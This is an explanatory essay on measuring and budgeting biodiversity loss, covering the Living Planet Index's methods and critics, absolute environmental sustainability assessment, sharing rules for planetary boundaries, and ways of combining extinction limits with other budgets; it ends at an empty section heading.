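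The index starts at 1 in 1970. It is a geometric mean, so it can change by a different percentage than the total number of animals. Our World in Data's *Living Planet Index* (2022) illustrates this with two populations of black rhino. Between 1980 and 2017, the population in Tanzania fell from 3,795 to 160, while the one in Botswana rose from 30 to 50. Their combined number fell by 95%. The average of the two percentage changes is a 15% fall, and the geometric mean is a 74% fall.

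WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* gives an average decline of 73% between 1970 and 2022, or about 2.5% a year, across 35,803 populations of 5,790 species. This is a weighted average of the changes in population size, not the share of animals lost or of populations shrinking. About half of the populations are stable or growing. The average decline is so large because the declines are larger than the increases and are often in heavily weighted groups, such as Latin American reptiles and amphibians.

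A few steep declines can therefore lower the index a lot. If nine populations stay the same and one falls by 99%, the index drops by 37%. In 2020 Brian Leung and colleagues found that leaving out fewer than 3% of populations, those with the most extreme declines, turned the overall decline into an increase. That test removed only declines, however. When the index team removes the most extreme 10% of both increases and declines, the 2026 figure changes from 73% to 64%.

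### Populations that fall to zero

A ratio with zero in it has no usable logarithm, so the team adds 1% of the population's average size to every count in a series that contains a zero. Suppose surveyors find 100 frogs in one population and none in the next survey of it. The average is 50, so the team adds 0.5 to both counts, and the population appears to fall from 100.5 to 0.5, a drop of 99.5%.

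The team also caps changes at tenfold a year, so the same 99.5% fall in frogs can count differently depending on the time between surveys. If the two surveys were a year apart, the fall counts as 90%. If they were four years apart, the method spreads the fall evenly over the four years, no single year reaches the cap, and the full 99.5% counts.

The calculation also gives the same result whether or not other frogs of the species survive in the next valley. In an index of ten equally weighted species, growth of about 80% in each of the other nine would cancel the full loss, even if the frog species were extinct worldwide. The LPI is an aggregate metric too, and it counts extinction as a very large decline.

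A zero can also be a mistake, because surveyors may have missed the animals. If they find them again later, the false recovery cancels out the false fall, but if the series ends with the zero, the false fall stays in the index. Cruz-Rodríguez, whose co-authors include members of the index team, says researchers have not fully explored how zeros and missing counts affect the result.

### The African counts

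In *Out of Africa comes no support for global biodiversity catastrophes*, Pimm, Davies and Gittleman (2026) examined 1,623 series of counts of land animals in sub-Saharan Africa. They reasoned that if people had pushed the biosphere past a dangerous limit, the damage should be obvious there, because the region's human population has grown three and a half times in 50 years.

Most of the series (65%) contain only two to four counts, and 584 contain just two. Some populations with two counts seem to grow or shrink tenfold from one year to the next, faster than the animals could breed, so many of these changes are probably counting errors. In series with seven or more counts, average growth is positive or close to zero, whereas a 73% decline over 50 years would require a fall of nearly 3% a year.

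They also looked at the 14 species with at least ten populations that each had five or more annual counts. Only the black rhino, which poachers kill for its horn, was declining in most places. For savanna elephants, they used a separate study of southern Africa, where about 75% of them live. Numbers there have risen slowly over the past 25 years, and some countries are considering culls.

These results are good evidence against a collapse of African wildlife everywhere, but weaker evidence about the average decline. All 14 species are mammals, which carry only about a fifth of the weight for Africa's land vertebrates in the global index. A rise in elephant numbers since 2000 could also have followed a large fall between 1970 and 2000. Populations that have been counted many times are more likely to live in parks with wardens than on land that farmers have cleared, where there may be no animals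 left to count.

Pimm and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They write that populations are as likely to grow as to shrink once they are separated from direct pressures, especially poaching and habitat loss. But those are among the main ways people reduce wildlife. So although the result suggests that there is no hidden general decline in protected places and that good management succeeds, it doesn't suggest that Africa has as many wild animals as it did in 1970.

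### The index team's defence

In Mail & Guardian's *University of Pretoria study challenges '70% wildlife decline' narrative* (2026), Johan du Toit, the Zoological Society's director of science, responded that the index is the most comprehensive assessment of its kind and that the society has always said clearly that it shows an average for monitored populations. In the same article, Pimm said the claimed decline of more than 70% is "not even remotely true." Du Toit's statement didn't address the number of counts.

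The team had already explained why it keeps short series. A study of 42 species of African savanna birds of prey has only two data points for each population, so excluding series with only two counts would discard the whole study. Living Planet Index's *About the Index* adds that amphibians appear almost entirely in short series, and that long-term data often come from species that are doing better. Dropping short series would remove noise but could also bias the remaining sample toward species that are doing better.

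This is a good answer to the charge that the team should delete the short series, but it doesn't show that those series are accurate. The team itself accepts, in McRae, Cornford and colleagues' *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool*, that short or sparse series tend to show declines and are more uncertain, and that random variation tends to push a geometric mean downwards. For example, if many populations start at their usual size of 100 and later stand at either 50 or 150, with equal chances, the average number of animals hasn't changed, but the geometric mean has fallen to about 87.

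In 2024 Anna Toszogyova, Jan Smyčka and David Storch argued that such problems, along with the treatment of zeros and the weighting, make the index overstate the decline. McRae, Marconi and colleagues (2025) defended the treatment of zeros and the use of sparse series, arguing mainly that removing data would leave some groups and regions even less well represented. In *Reply to*, Storch, Smyčka and Toszogyova answered that many of these points had already come up during review of their paper.

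According to Our World in Data, excluding series with less than ten years of data reduces the decline in the 2026 index from 73% to 40%. "Less than ten years of data" probably means fewer than ten yearly counts, rather than a span of less than ten years. In the 2024 edition, excluding series that spanned less than ten years changed the result by only four percentage points, while excluding those with few counts had a much larger effect.

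Neither 73% nor 40% is clearly right, since the first includes more noise and the second relies on a less representative sample. Even an average decline of 40% would be serious. The team's published error range for 2024, 67% to 78%, understates the real uncertainty because it reflects differences among species but leaves out errors in the counts.

The 2024 index put the decline in Africa at 76%, with a wide uncertainty range of 49% to 89%. The 2026 edition puts it at 80%, according to allAfrica's *Africa's Wildlife Population Plunges By 80% in Five Decades, WWF Warns* (2026), but the team advises against comparing editions because the set of populations changes.

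### Animal counts as a test of the boundary

Pimm and colleagues present the African results as evidence against planetary boundaries as well as the index. They write that crossing a biodiversity boundary, "with its expected tipping point", should have produced widespread declines. But Rockström's team had said in 2017 that they expected no such tipping point, so the lack of collapse in Africa doesn't contradict them. It does count against public claims that crossing the boundary has already caused a general collapse of wildlife.

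Trends in monitored vertebrates are weak evidence about either of the boundary's measures, the extinction rate and people's share of plant growth. A species can lose 99% of its members without adding to the extinction rate, and it won't add to it later if it recovers, as the numbat has begun to. Every elephant and zebra population in Africa could also be stable while hundreds of species of insects and snails die out each year. Ritchie (2026) notes in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations* that the index doesn't yet include invertebrates or plants, so the mountain snail's extinction wouldn't affect it.

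The link to plant growth is also weak. Farmers could take most of the growth outside a national park while the antelope inside it thrived. A fairer test would compare animal numbers in places where people take different shares of that growth, including unprotected land.

Population declines are still useful as a warning, because a species usually becomes scarce before it dies out. WWF's report makes the related argument that the LPI, the Red List Index, the Biodiversity Intactness Index and the record of extinctions all show the same trend. Their agreement supports the view that biodiversity is declining, but it can't show whether 10 E/MSY is the right limit, because all four would also be getting worse if the right limit were 2 or 50.

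Evidence for or against a biodiversity boundary would have to connect species loss to its effects on ecosystems. Montoya and colleagues propose measuring how much ecosystems change when disturbed, how quickly they recover, how much they fluctuate and how long they last. They would use the results to manage particular fisheries, forests and pollinators, without a global limit. Supporters of a boundary could use the same measurements to learn how sharply ecosystems deteriorate as species are lost, which they need to know before they can say how much risk a limit of 10 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY) allows.

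## Dividing a planetary limit into budgets

Even if everyone agreed on a limit for the whole planet, a dairy or a dam builder would still need to know how much of it they could use. Analysts try to work this out by converting the limit into an amount of harm and dividing that amount among countries, companies and products. The result depends heavily on views about fairness. Most studies leave out extinction because nobody has a reliable way to convert its limit into an amount of harm.

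### Four kinds of limit

Some limits apply to a stock that people can use only once. Warming depends roughly on all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, so a temperature limit leaves a fixed amount that they can still emit. In 2021 the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, put that amount at about 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020, for an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. At 40 billion tonnes a year, people would use it up by the middle of 2032.

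The phosphorus limit applies to a yearly flow. Farmers can put 6.2 million tonnes on cropland each year. Like the carbon total, this is already a budget, so governments could divide it without converting it.

The forest limit requires 75% of the original forest to remain, so up to 25% can be missing at any time. That 25% is a budget for land in use, and a farmer who lets trees grow back frees up part of it for someone else. The limit doesn't set a yearly allowance for clearing. With forest cover at 59%, that allowance depends on how fast governments want the missing 16 percentage points to return.

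The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air is also a state, and estimates of the yearly emissions it allows vary widely. *How to bring absolute sustainability into decision-making* (Ryberg, Owsianiak and colleagues, 2018) uses 3.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, the average between 2000 and 2300 that would bring the concentration down to about 361 ppm, close to the boundary of 350 ppm. *Environmental sustainability of European production and consumption assessed against planetary boundaries* (Sala, Crenna and colleagues, 2020) starts from a warming limit of 2°C and uses 6.8 billion tonnes, counting all greenhouse gases. *Metrics for a nature-positive world* (Xue and Bakshi, 2022) cites 29.9 billion tonnes, also for 2°C. The last two figures differ more than fourfold, probably because they assume different periods, and a rate that people could keep up forever has to be much lower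 than one for a few decades.

The extinction limit is a rate per million species, so converting it to a yearly number of extinctions requires an estimate of how many species exist. Unlike the phosphorus limit, the resulting budget is hard to divide among companies, because a company can't cause a ten-thousandth of an extinction.

### The steps of an assessment

Ordinary LCA can show that one bottle does less harm than another, but total harm will still rise if people buy enough of the better bottle. An absolute environmental sustainability assessment (AESA) compares an activity's impact with its assigned share of an environmental limit. In 2025, the European Commission's research centre published the first practical manual for AESA, *Guidance for applying absolute environmental sustainability assessment on activities at different scales*, by Bjørn, Paulillo and colleagues. Its nine steps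 can be grouped into four tasks.

The analyst first measures the activity's impact over its whole life cycle, using accounting rules under which the impacts of all activities add up to the world total. The second task is to express the limit in the same unit as the impact, and the third is to assign the activity a share. The last is to compare the two:

ratio = impact ÷ (limit × share)

A ratio of 4 means the activity has to cut its impact by three quarters to fit its budget. Bjørn and colleagues tell analysts to make this comparison separately for each kind of impact, so spare room in one budget doesn't cancel an excess in another.

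The analyst also has to decide whether to divide the whole limit or only what is left of it. Ryberg and colleagues divide the whole limit, which for carbon dioxide is the 72 ppm between the pre-industrial level and the boundary. Because the concentration is already above the boundary, dividing only what is left would make every new activity with any emissions unsustainable, including a solar farm that replaces a coal plant. Dividing the whole limit works for flows and for states that can recover, but not for a stock, because dividing the original carbon total would allocate tonnes that others have already emitted.

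### Three ways to divide phosphorus

Suppose a country has 0.1% of the world's people, 0.2% of its phosphorus use and 0.3% of its economic output. The world uses 18.2 million tonnes of phosphorus, so the country uses 36,400 tonnes. Its government plans to cut this to 12,000 tonnes.

| Sharing rule | Budget (tonnes a year) | Ratio now | Ratio after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per person | 6,200 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
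| Past use | 12,400 | 2.9 | 0.97 |
| Economic value | 18,600 | 2.0 | 0.65 |

After the cut, the country uses almost twice its budget under the first rule but is within budget under the other two, even though its farmers spread the same amount of fertilizer in all three cases.

Under the past-use rule, every country would get the same ratio, however careful or wasteful its farmers were, because the ratio is the world's use divided by the limit, at present 2.9. The rule therefore can't be used to identify who is using too much. It requires everyone to cut by the same percentage, which is hardest on those who have already made the easy cuts.

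Dividing a budget by economic value favours activities that earn a lot relative to the harm they do, such as banking. Equal shares per person avoid both problems but don't determine how much a cement works or a loaf of bread should get. Analysts therefore often give each country a budget based on its population, then divide it among products according to how much people spend on them. *Sharing the safe operating space* also starts with individuals, then combines their shares into budgets for whole industries.

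Bjørn and colleagues describe eight rules, including ones that give smaller shares to countries that have high past emissions or can better afford cuts. They don't endorse any of the rules or expect consensus, and they ask analysts to apply at least two and explain why each might be fair. This is reasonable advice, but the government in the example could still choose past use and economic value and announce that it had passed both tests.

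### Washing Europe's clothes

Ryberg and colleagues, several of whom worked for the detergent maker Unilever, applied four rules to all the laundry in the European Union, about 34 billion washes a year. They assumed that everyone washed at 40°C with the same liquid detergent, made partly from palm kernel oil. In the long run, this washing would raise the carbon dioxide concentration by 0.43 ppm, or 0.60% of the 72 ppm available. They also modelled a best case with cold washing, better machines, cleaner electricity and palm oil from high-yield plantations that cause no deforestation. That cut the climate impact by 75%.

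| Sharing rule | Laundry's share of the limit | Ratio now | Ratio in the best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per person, then value added | 0.007% | 86 | 21 |
| Per person, then spending | 0.018% | 33 | 8 |
| Spending only | 0.039% | 15 | 4 |
| Past use | 0.36% | 1.7 | 0.4 |

In the best case, laundry stays within its carbon budget when the budget is based on past use, but exceeds it by at least a factor of four under the other rules. The share based only on spending is about twice the share that starts from population because Europeans' share of world spending is about twice their share of world population.

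The strictest result is partly due to missing data. The researchers could find value added only for detergents, so under the value-added rule they compared the impact of detergent, water and electricity with a budget for detergent alone. Most of the climate impact comes from energy used during washing, which that budget doesn't cover.

Even without that row, the choice of sharing rule affects the result more than the scientific uncertainties do. Depending on the rule, the share assigned for a given limit typically varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Uncertainty in the life cycle data was about a factor of ten, and uncertainty about where the boundaries lie was smaller. Ryberg and colleagues suggest calling an activity sustainable only if it stays within budget in 95% of simulations that draw on at least four sharing rules. This would make it harder for an activity to qualify, but the result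 would still depend on which rules the analyst picked.

The study also shows why separate budgets are useful. Cleaner electricity halved laundry's effect on carbon dioxide concentration but raised its pressure on rivers in dry regions by about a fifth, because the future supply included more hydropower and wood.

### Basic needs

Heide and Gjerris (2024) argue in *Embedded but overlooked values* that past-use and spending rules conflict with the purpose of AESA, which they take to be letting everyone meet basic needs within the planet's limits. They report that the same rules also appear outside academic studies, in the Science Based Targets initiative, a scheme for corporate climate targets whose more than 4,000 participating companies represent over a third of the world economy.

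Suppose two households share a limit of 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The rich one has been emitting 18 tonnes a year and the poor one 2, so dividing the limit in proportion to past emissions gives them 9 and 1. If each needs 3 tonnes for food, heating and basic transport, the poor household gets 2 tonnes less than it needs, even though the limit could cover both households' needs with 4 tonnes left over. Dividing the limit in proportion to spending gives the same result if the rich household spends nine times as much.

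Heide and Gjerris would secure a minimum for everyone first and allow no luxuries that leave someone else below it. Equal shares of 5 tonnes would also meet the minimum for these two households, but not if one of them lived somewhere cold and needed 6.

Supporters of AESA have started to develop such rules. Kromand, Tilsted and Bjørn (2025), in *Developing sufficiency-based sharing principles for absolute environmental sustainability assessment*, estimated the impacts of giving everyone in Denmark a decent standard of living in 2050 and used them to assign budgets for essentials. A second rule is based on how much of a luxury each product is, judged by how quickly spending on it rises with income. This is practical because the data exist, but it is a rough guide to need. Spending on cigarettes often rises little as people get richer, so they could count as a necessity.

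### Results for the European Union

Sala and colleagues compared the EU's consumption in 2010 with limits for 16 kinds of impact, which they converted into LCA units. The EU had less than a tenth of the world's people, but its consumption used more than 90% of the world's climate budget. Divided equally, the climate limit was 985 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per person a year. The average European exceeded it at least eightfold, with food alone accounting for about 3.4 tonnes.

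They suggest a target of about 350 kilograms for food, a cut of 90%. This keeps food at its present 35% of the total, so the study divides the limit equally among people but divides each person's budget according to past use. A rule that put needs first would probably give food a larger share.

Some of the converted limits are very uncertain. For fine particles in the air, alternative calculations gave limits that differed by up to six orders of magnitude. For nitrogen reaching the sea, the world was within the converted limit, although the planetary boundaries framework puts nitrogen far beyond its boundary. Sala and colleagues suspect that poor data explain the discrepancy. The two limits also apply to different quantities. The framework's limit is for nitrogen that people fix from the air, and the LCA limit is for nitrogen that ends up in the sea.

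A newer EU study, one of the three cases used by Bjørn and colleagues, covers 13 impacts in the framework's own units. If the budgets are divided equally per person, EU consumption exceeds nine of them, by factors from 2.65 for aerosols to 122 for water in dry river basins. If they are divided by past use, it also exceeds nine, but by less. Under rules that consider historical emissions or ability to pay, it exceeds 11. Paulillo, Wierzgala and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of converting the limits. They found that with equal shares the EU exceeds at least one limit under every method, but that a past-use rule can reverse this conclusion. According to the European Commission's *Consumption Footprint*, officials can now use yearly updates of such figures to check whether the EU stays within planetary boundaries.

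The choice of rule made less difference in the guidance's case of 40 Danish residential buildings. The buildings exceeded their budgets for five of 15 impacts under every rule, and for a sixth, toxic pollution of fresh water, under only some. Most rules lead to the same conclusion when an activity is many times over its budget.

The third case is UltraTech, India's largest cement company, which promised to cut direct emissions per tonne of product by 27% between 2017 and 2032. By 2023 it had cut them by 12%, from 0.632 to 0.557 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and Bjørn and colleagues consider it on track. But production grew from 59 million to 112 million tonnes over the same period, so direct emissions rose by two thirds, from about 37 million to 62 million tonnes. Some of that growth may have replaced cement from rivals that emit more per tonne, but a target per tonne is still not a budget, because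 it doesn't limit how much cement the company makes.

### Phosphorus from two products

In *Life cycle assessment-based Absolute Environmental Sustainability Assessment is also relative*, Guinée, de Koning and Heijungs (2022) raise a more basic objection. They imagine a world with only two products, A and B, and a phosphorus limit of 1 billion kilograms a year. Generating electricity there releases 5 kilograms of phosphorus per megajoule.

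| Phosphorus per unit (kg) | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for production (2 and 6 megajoules) | 10 | 30 |
| Rest of production | 9 | 18 |
| Use | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 50 |

If A and B do the same job, A is better per unit, but whether 20 or 50 kilograms per unit is sustainable depends on total emissions. The limit allows 50 million units of A a year, or 20 million of B. If people consume 40 million units of A and 20 million of B in a year, A emits 800 million kilograms and B emits 1 billion. Either amount alone would be within the limit, but together they exceed it by 80%.

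Judging either product still requires a rule for dividing the limit between them. If each product gets half, people can have 25 million units of A and 10 million of B. If the limit is divided according to past use, they can have about 22 million units of A and 11 million of B.

Guinée and colleagues then identify three problems with time. LCA databases record emissions per megajoule or per kilogram, but not the period in which they occurred. Most assessments cover one unit of a product, not a year's consumption. One unit's emissions can also occur in different years, as when a factory releases 19 kilograms while making product A and the buyer releases the last kilogram years later. Only seven of the 45 studies they reviewed dealt with any of these problems, even implicitly.

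The fullest answer they found comes from Ryberg's group, which assesses a year's consumption and assumes demand stays the same. If people buy 40 million units of A every year and use them the following year, each year's emissions are 760 million kilograms from making new units and 40 million from using old ones. The total of 800 million matches the life cycle figure.

The assumption works less well for things that last. Spreading a dam's construction emissions over 50 years is accurate if a country builds one dam a year, but badly wrong if it builds 50 at once. Ryberg's group accepts that people will meet the same needs in different ways in future. Guinée and colleagues call constant demand unrealistic. They add that the shares would have to cover every product exactly once, whereas a torch and the battery inside it can easily both get a budget for the same emissions. They want researchers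 to keep developing the method but stop calling it "absolute".

Bjørn and colleagues concede that treating all emissions as if they happened in one year may be a poor assumption. They say analysts can instead compare impacts and budgets for each place and year, which is more accurate but takes much more data. Their building and EU cases both divide lifetime impacts by lifespan.

The timing objection is strong for yearly flows such as phosphorus. It matters much less for a stock, because a tonne of carbon dioxide uses up about the same part of the remaining total whenever someone emits it. Both need a sharing rule, so calling the verdict "absolute" is misleading even where the limit itself is sound.

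### Biodiversity budgets for companies

The laundry study leaves out biosphere integrity because no adequate model links a product to changes in it. Paulillo and colleagues name the same gap as a key limitation of their work. A company can therefore pass an AESA without anyone assessing whether it causes extinctions.

Wolff, Gondran and Brodhag (2017), in *Detecting unsustainable pressures exerted on biodiversity by a company*, studied the farming stage of the food range sold by the French supermarket group Casino. They found no agreed limit for biodiversity, so they used limits for the separate pressures that drive species loss. Several of the pressures exceeded the company's budgets, and a few product categories caused much of the damage.

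A buyer at Casino can act on this, but could not act on a share of the world's extinction rate. However, Wolff and colleagues describe staying within such limits as necessary but not sufficient for halting biodiversity loss. For example, the builder of the mountain dam could stay within budgets for land, water and carbon and still wipe out the snail.

Local differences complicate budgets even for impacts that are easier to measure. Xue and Bakshi describe three ways to set a budget. A top-down budget is a share of the global limit, a bottom-up budget starts from what local ecosystems can bear, and a hybrid combines the two, for example by taking the smaller figure. If a bottling plant's share of the global water limit is 10 million cubic metres a year but its river can spare only 2 million, the top-down budget would let the plant take five times what the river can spare, while a hybrid budget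 that takes the smaller figure would limit it to 2 million.

Xue and Bakshi also argue that dividing a global limit among everyone gives landowners little reason to restore nature. If a farmer plants a wood that absorbs 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and the whole world shares the extra capacity, the farmer's own budget hardly changes. They would instead credit the 100 tonnes to the farmer and add a share of regional and global capacity. This rewards restoration, but it also gives larger budgets to people who own forests, including those who did nothing to create them.

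Local budgets would protect the snail only if they included species. A limit on water taken from the mountain springs might happen to save it, but the dam's owner would earn credit for the carbon absorbed by a new wood beside the reservoir whether or not the snail survived. A budget for the snail would have to specify how many snails or how much of the spring must remain, which the safe minimum standard already requires.

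## Whether unbounded harms can be combined with finite budgets

A budget allows a finite amount of harm, but people who oppose budgets for extinction often say that the loss has no limit. That could mean that the harm has no maximum size, that it never ends, or that it matters infinitely. It is easy to set a budget for harm that has no maximum size, and possible to set one for harm that never ends if the unit is changed, but impossible to set one for harm that matters infinitely.

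### Three meanings of "unbounded"

Carbon emissions have no fixed maximum. People could emit ten or a hundred times the remaining carbon budget if they found enough fuel to burn. Emissions can still be compared with a finite budget, because a company that emits 400 times its share gets a ratio of 400. Extinctions do have a maximum, since people can't wipe out more species than exist.

Species-years are the wrong unit for a budget because extinction is permanent, so no finite budget can cover even one extinction. Suppose a government allows 1,000 species-years of loss. Twenty species that each disappear for 50 years would use up the budget. A single extinction would use it up in 1,000 years, and the excess would then grow every year, even if nobody did any further damage.

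A finite budget can cover the unbounded harm of extinction if it counts each extinction once, or if it limits how many species are missing at any given time, as the forest limit does for missing forest. If the government allows 1,000 missing species, a species that returns after 50 years makes room for another, but an extinct species counts toward the limit forever.

If one extinction is infinitely bad, no finite benefit can justify it, so someone who believes this cannot also support a budget that permits 20 extinctions a year. They could accept 20 as a forecast of how many extinctions people will fail to prevent, but their target would have to be as few as possible.

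Another view is that the first 20 extinctions each year have a finite weight and the 21st has an infinite one. This is consistent, but hard to defend if the limit exists because each species is irreplaceable. Losing a snail species would count for little unless 20 other species had already gone extinct that year, in which case it would outweigh everything else.

### What a limit on the rate permits

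The planetary boundary of 10 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY) allows about 20 extinctions a year among the 2 million described species. At that rate, if no new species evolved, the share lost after t years would be 1 − e^(−t/100,000), which is 1% after 1,000 years, half after about 69,000 years and 63% after 100,000 years.

New species do evolve, but slowly. *A Welfare Economic Approach to Planetary Boundaries* (Sureth, Kalkuhl and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of three to six new species a year for all life on Earth. The boundary allows about 80 extinctions a year among 8 million species, which is 13 to 27 times as many. People could therefore stay within the limit every year and still eventually lose most species. Even if the two rates were equal, only the number of species would stay constant, since a new species of beetle is no substitute for an extinct species of snail.

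A limit on the extinction rate makes most sense as a temporary measure. In *A biodiversity target based on species extinctions*, Rounsevell, Harfoot and colleagues (2020) proposed keeping extinctions of described species below 20 a year for the next 100 years, then reducing them towards the natural rate. They hoped that a single number, like the 2°C climate target, would spur policy. Gregory confirms, in a blog post with the same title, that the figure of 20 comes from multiplying the planetary boundary by 2 million species.

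The table compares this proposal with three alternatives. It assumes 2 million species at the start, no new species evolving, and a natural extinction rate of 1 E/MSY. The last row counts only extinctions that people cause.

| Rule | Lost after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 extinctions a year forever | 2,000 | 20,000 | all 2 million |
| 10 E/MSY forever | 2,000 | 19,900 | 1.26 million |
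| 20 a year for a century, then the natural rate | 2,000 | 3,800 | 192,000 |
| A cap of 2,000 in total | at most 2,000 | at most 2,000 | at most 2,000 |

The cap fits a permanent loss best because it limits total losses, as a carbon budget limits total emissions. But people could use it up in a decade, and every later generation would then be allowed no further losses. Nobody has found a scientific reason to set the cap at 2,000 rather than 200.

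### Can anyone measure 20 extinctions a year?

Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *New species extinction target proposed for global nature rescue plan* (2020) describes the proposed limit of 20 extinctions a year as easy to communicate and measure. It is easy to communicate, but whether the world meets it depends on whether governments count recorded extinctions or estimated ones. IUCN has documented 935 extinctions since 1500, or fewer than two a year, which is about a tenth of the limit. At the 100 E/MSY that Pimm and colleagues estimated for well-known groups, 200 described species would be dying out every year, ten times the limit.

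Gregory accepts that extinctions are hard to identify as they happen, and suggests tracking substitutes such as the number of Critically Endangered species in a group. That would work better for year-to-year decisions, but a falling number would need checking, because a species also leaves the category when it dies out.

Other researchers object to having one headline target at all. *Set ambitious goals for biodiversity and sustainability* (Díaz, Zafra-Calvo and colleagues, 2020) warns that people can "game" a single target by improving the chosen number at the expense of the rest of nature. Andy Purvis, a co-author, told a conference in Davos that it would be dangerous to combine conserving the biodiversity people need and conserving biodiversity for its own sake in one target (Future Earth's *Biodiversity Needs More Than One Target*, 2020). Gregory says the extinction target was never meant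 to stand alone, so the two sides disagree mainly about emphasis.

### The case for zero

Williams, Watson and colleagues (2020), in *A robust goal is needed for species*, wanted governments to halt all human-caused extinctions from 2020 onwards. They were responding to a draft UN goal of reducing the percentage of species threatened with extinction, which governments could have met by letting threatened species go extinct. If 28 of 100 species are threatened and five of those go extinct, 23 of the remaining 95 are threatened. The share falls from 28% to 24%, which would count as progress towards the goal.

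The team's goal leaves out natural extinctions, such as those caused by volcanoes, because nobody can prevent them. It includes species that past damage has already put on course to die out, which the team believes people can still save with enough money and effort. That is probably too optimistic for some species, such as one whose last few members are all male.

Zero extinctions works well as an aim but less well as a strict limit. If a government promises no extinctions after 2020, the first one breaks the promise, which then gives no guidance about how hard to try to prevent the second. A yearly target of zero avoids this problem because it resets each year.

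The agreement that governments adopted in 2022 combines a target of zero extinctions for some species with a target rate for all species. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *2050 Goals* include halting human-induced extinction of known threatened species and, by 2050, reducing the extinction rate and risk of all species tenfold. A tenfold cut from 100 E/MSY would reduce the rate to the planetary boundary. Having two targets is sensible because officials can protect a species they know is in danger but can only estimate losses among the rest. The Center for Biological Diversity, an American campaign group, criticizes the agreement for not requiring an immediate halt to human-caused extinctions.

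Progress has been slow under either kind of target. Countries first reviewed the agreement in October 2026 and found that the world was off track to meet the agreement's 23 targets for 2030 (Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature*, 2026).

### Four ways to combine budgets

Suppose a government has chosen its limits and given a new project a budget for each harm. Project A would use 90% of its climate budget, 90% of its phosphorus budget and none of its extinction budget. Project B would use 20% of its climate budget and 20% of its phosphorus budget, but would exceed its extinction budget by 10%.

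The simplest rule is to add the shares. A scores 1.8 and B scores 1.5, so B ranks better even though only B exceeds a limit. In the sum, B's unused climate and phosphorus budgets offset its extra extinctions.

Another rule compares each project's highest share, which is 0.9 for A and 1.1 for B, and so favours A. Lexical priority looks at extinction first and also favours A. The last rule adds a penalty for each harm that grows without limit as the project approaches its budget:

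penalty = share ÷ (1 − share), and infinite once the share reaches 1

A's penalty is 9 + 9 + 0 = 18, while B's is infinite, so A wins again.

The three rules that favour A give different results when the numbers change. The next table adds a case in which B uses 0.8 of its extinction budget and one in which A uses 1.2 times its climate and phosphorus budgets.

| Rule | Original projects | B's extinction share is 0.8 | A's climate and phosphorus shares are 1.2 |
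|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | B | B | B |
| Highest share | A | B | B |
| Extinction first | A | A | A |
| Infinite penalty | A | B | no ranking |

Each rule has a weakness. Putting extinction first would rank a project that used five times its climate budget above one that used 1% of its extinction budget. Comparing only the highest shares would rank a project that used 0.9 of each of the three budgets above one that used 0.91 of one budget and none of the other two. The infinite penalty can't rank two projects that both exceed a limit.

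Giving extinction more weight can correct the sum in some cases, but no finite weight works in every case. Doubling the weight raises B's score to 2.6, which is enough to reverse the original result. But suppose one project uses exactly all of its three budgets, and another uses 1.001 times its extinction budget and nothing else. Only the first is within its limits, yet it scores lower than the second only if extinction has more than 2,000 times the weight of each of the other two harms. A smaller excess would require a larger weight.

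It is usually better to reject the projects that exceed a limit and then use weights to compare the rest. This leaves only A in the original case. If B's extinction share were 0.8, both projects would remain, and the government could decide how much weight to give each harm.

### A budget of zero

The rules that use shares all fail when the budget is zero, because they divide by the budget. The planetary boundary for untested synthetic chemicals is zero, and so is the extinction limit that Williams and colleagues want. The ratio is undefined whether a factory releases a million kilograms of an untested chemical, one kilogram, or none. The analyst has to report the amount itself and whether it is above zero.

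Very small budgets cause a milder form of the same problem. If the mountain dam's share is a millionth of one year's 80 extinctions, it may cause 0.00008 of an extinction, and wiping out the snail uses 12,500 times that. If this ratio were added to a few others between 0 and 10, it would determine the result. When an extinction is certain, a sum of budget shares can therefore work almost like a ban, because the loss of one species far exceeds any one project's budget.

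### When the units decide the ranking

Adding raw quantities is worse than adding shares, because the result can depend on the units. Welsch gives an example with Dutch data in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*. Between 1980 and 1985, sulphur dioxide pollution fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus pollution rose from 306 to 310 thousand tonnes. The average fell from 258 to 255, which suggests an improvement. If the same phosphorus figures are given in hundreds of tonnes, as 3,060 and 3,100, the average rises from 1,635 to 1,650, which suggests a deterioration.

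The geometric mean avoids this. It multiplies the two numbers and takes the square root, so changing the unit of either one multiplies the result for both years by the same factor. In the Dutch case, the geometric mean falls by 1.8% whatever the units.

Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, worked out which indices give the same ranking when units change. For quantities with a true zero and independent units, such as tonnes of different pollutants, a weighted geometric mean is essentially the only option if the index must also change smoothly and respond to every pollutant. An ordinary average preserves the ranking only if all the units change by the same factor. If the zero point is also arbitrary, as with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, only an index based on a single variable preserves the ranking.

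The result applies only to numbers above zero, and most projects cause no extinctions. Project A's extinction share is zero, so its geometric mean is zero and would still be zero if A used a thousand times its climate budget. The geometric mean also permits exchanges few people would accept. With equal weights, halving phosphorus pollution would cancel a doubling of the extinction rate.

Dividing by a limit removes the units, since 12,000 tonnes is the same share of 6,200 tonnes whether both are converted to kilograms or pounds. But the choice of limit then affects the total, as the choice of unit did before. If researchers halved the extinction limit, B's share would rise from 1.1 to 2.2 and its total from 1.5 to 2.6, and the sum would favour A. Welsch points out that the choice of such reference values is always somewhat arbitrary. The boundary of 10 E/MSY is not based on a known threshold,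 yet in a sum of shares it determines how heavily extinctions count, although nobody chose it for that purpose.

Counting how many harms have got worse also avoids units, but it can give contradictory results. In another of Welsch's examples, three pollutants start at 2, 6 and 3, move to 4, 4 and 4, and end at 1, 5 and 5. Two of the three get worse at each step, yet two of the three end lower than they started.

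### Are limits and trade-offs incompatible?

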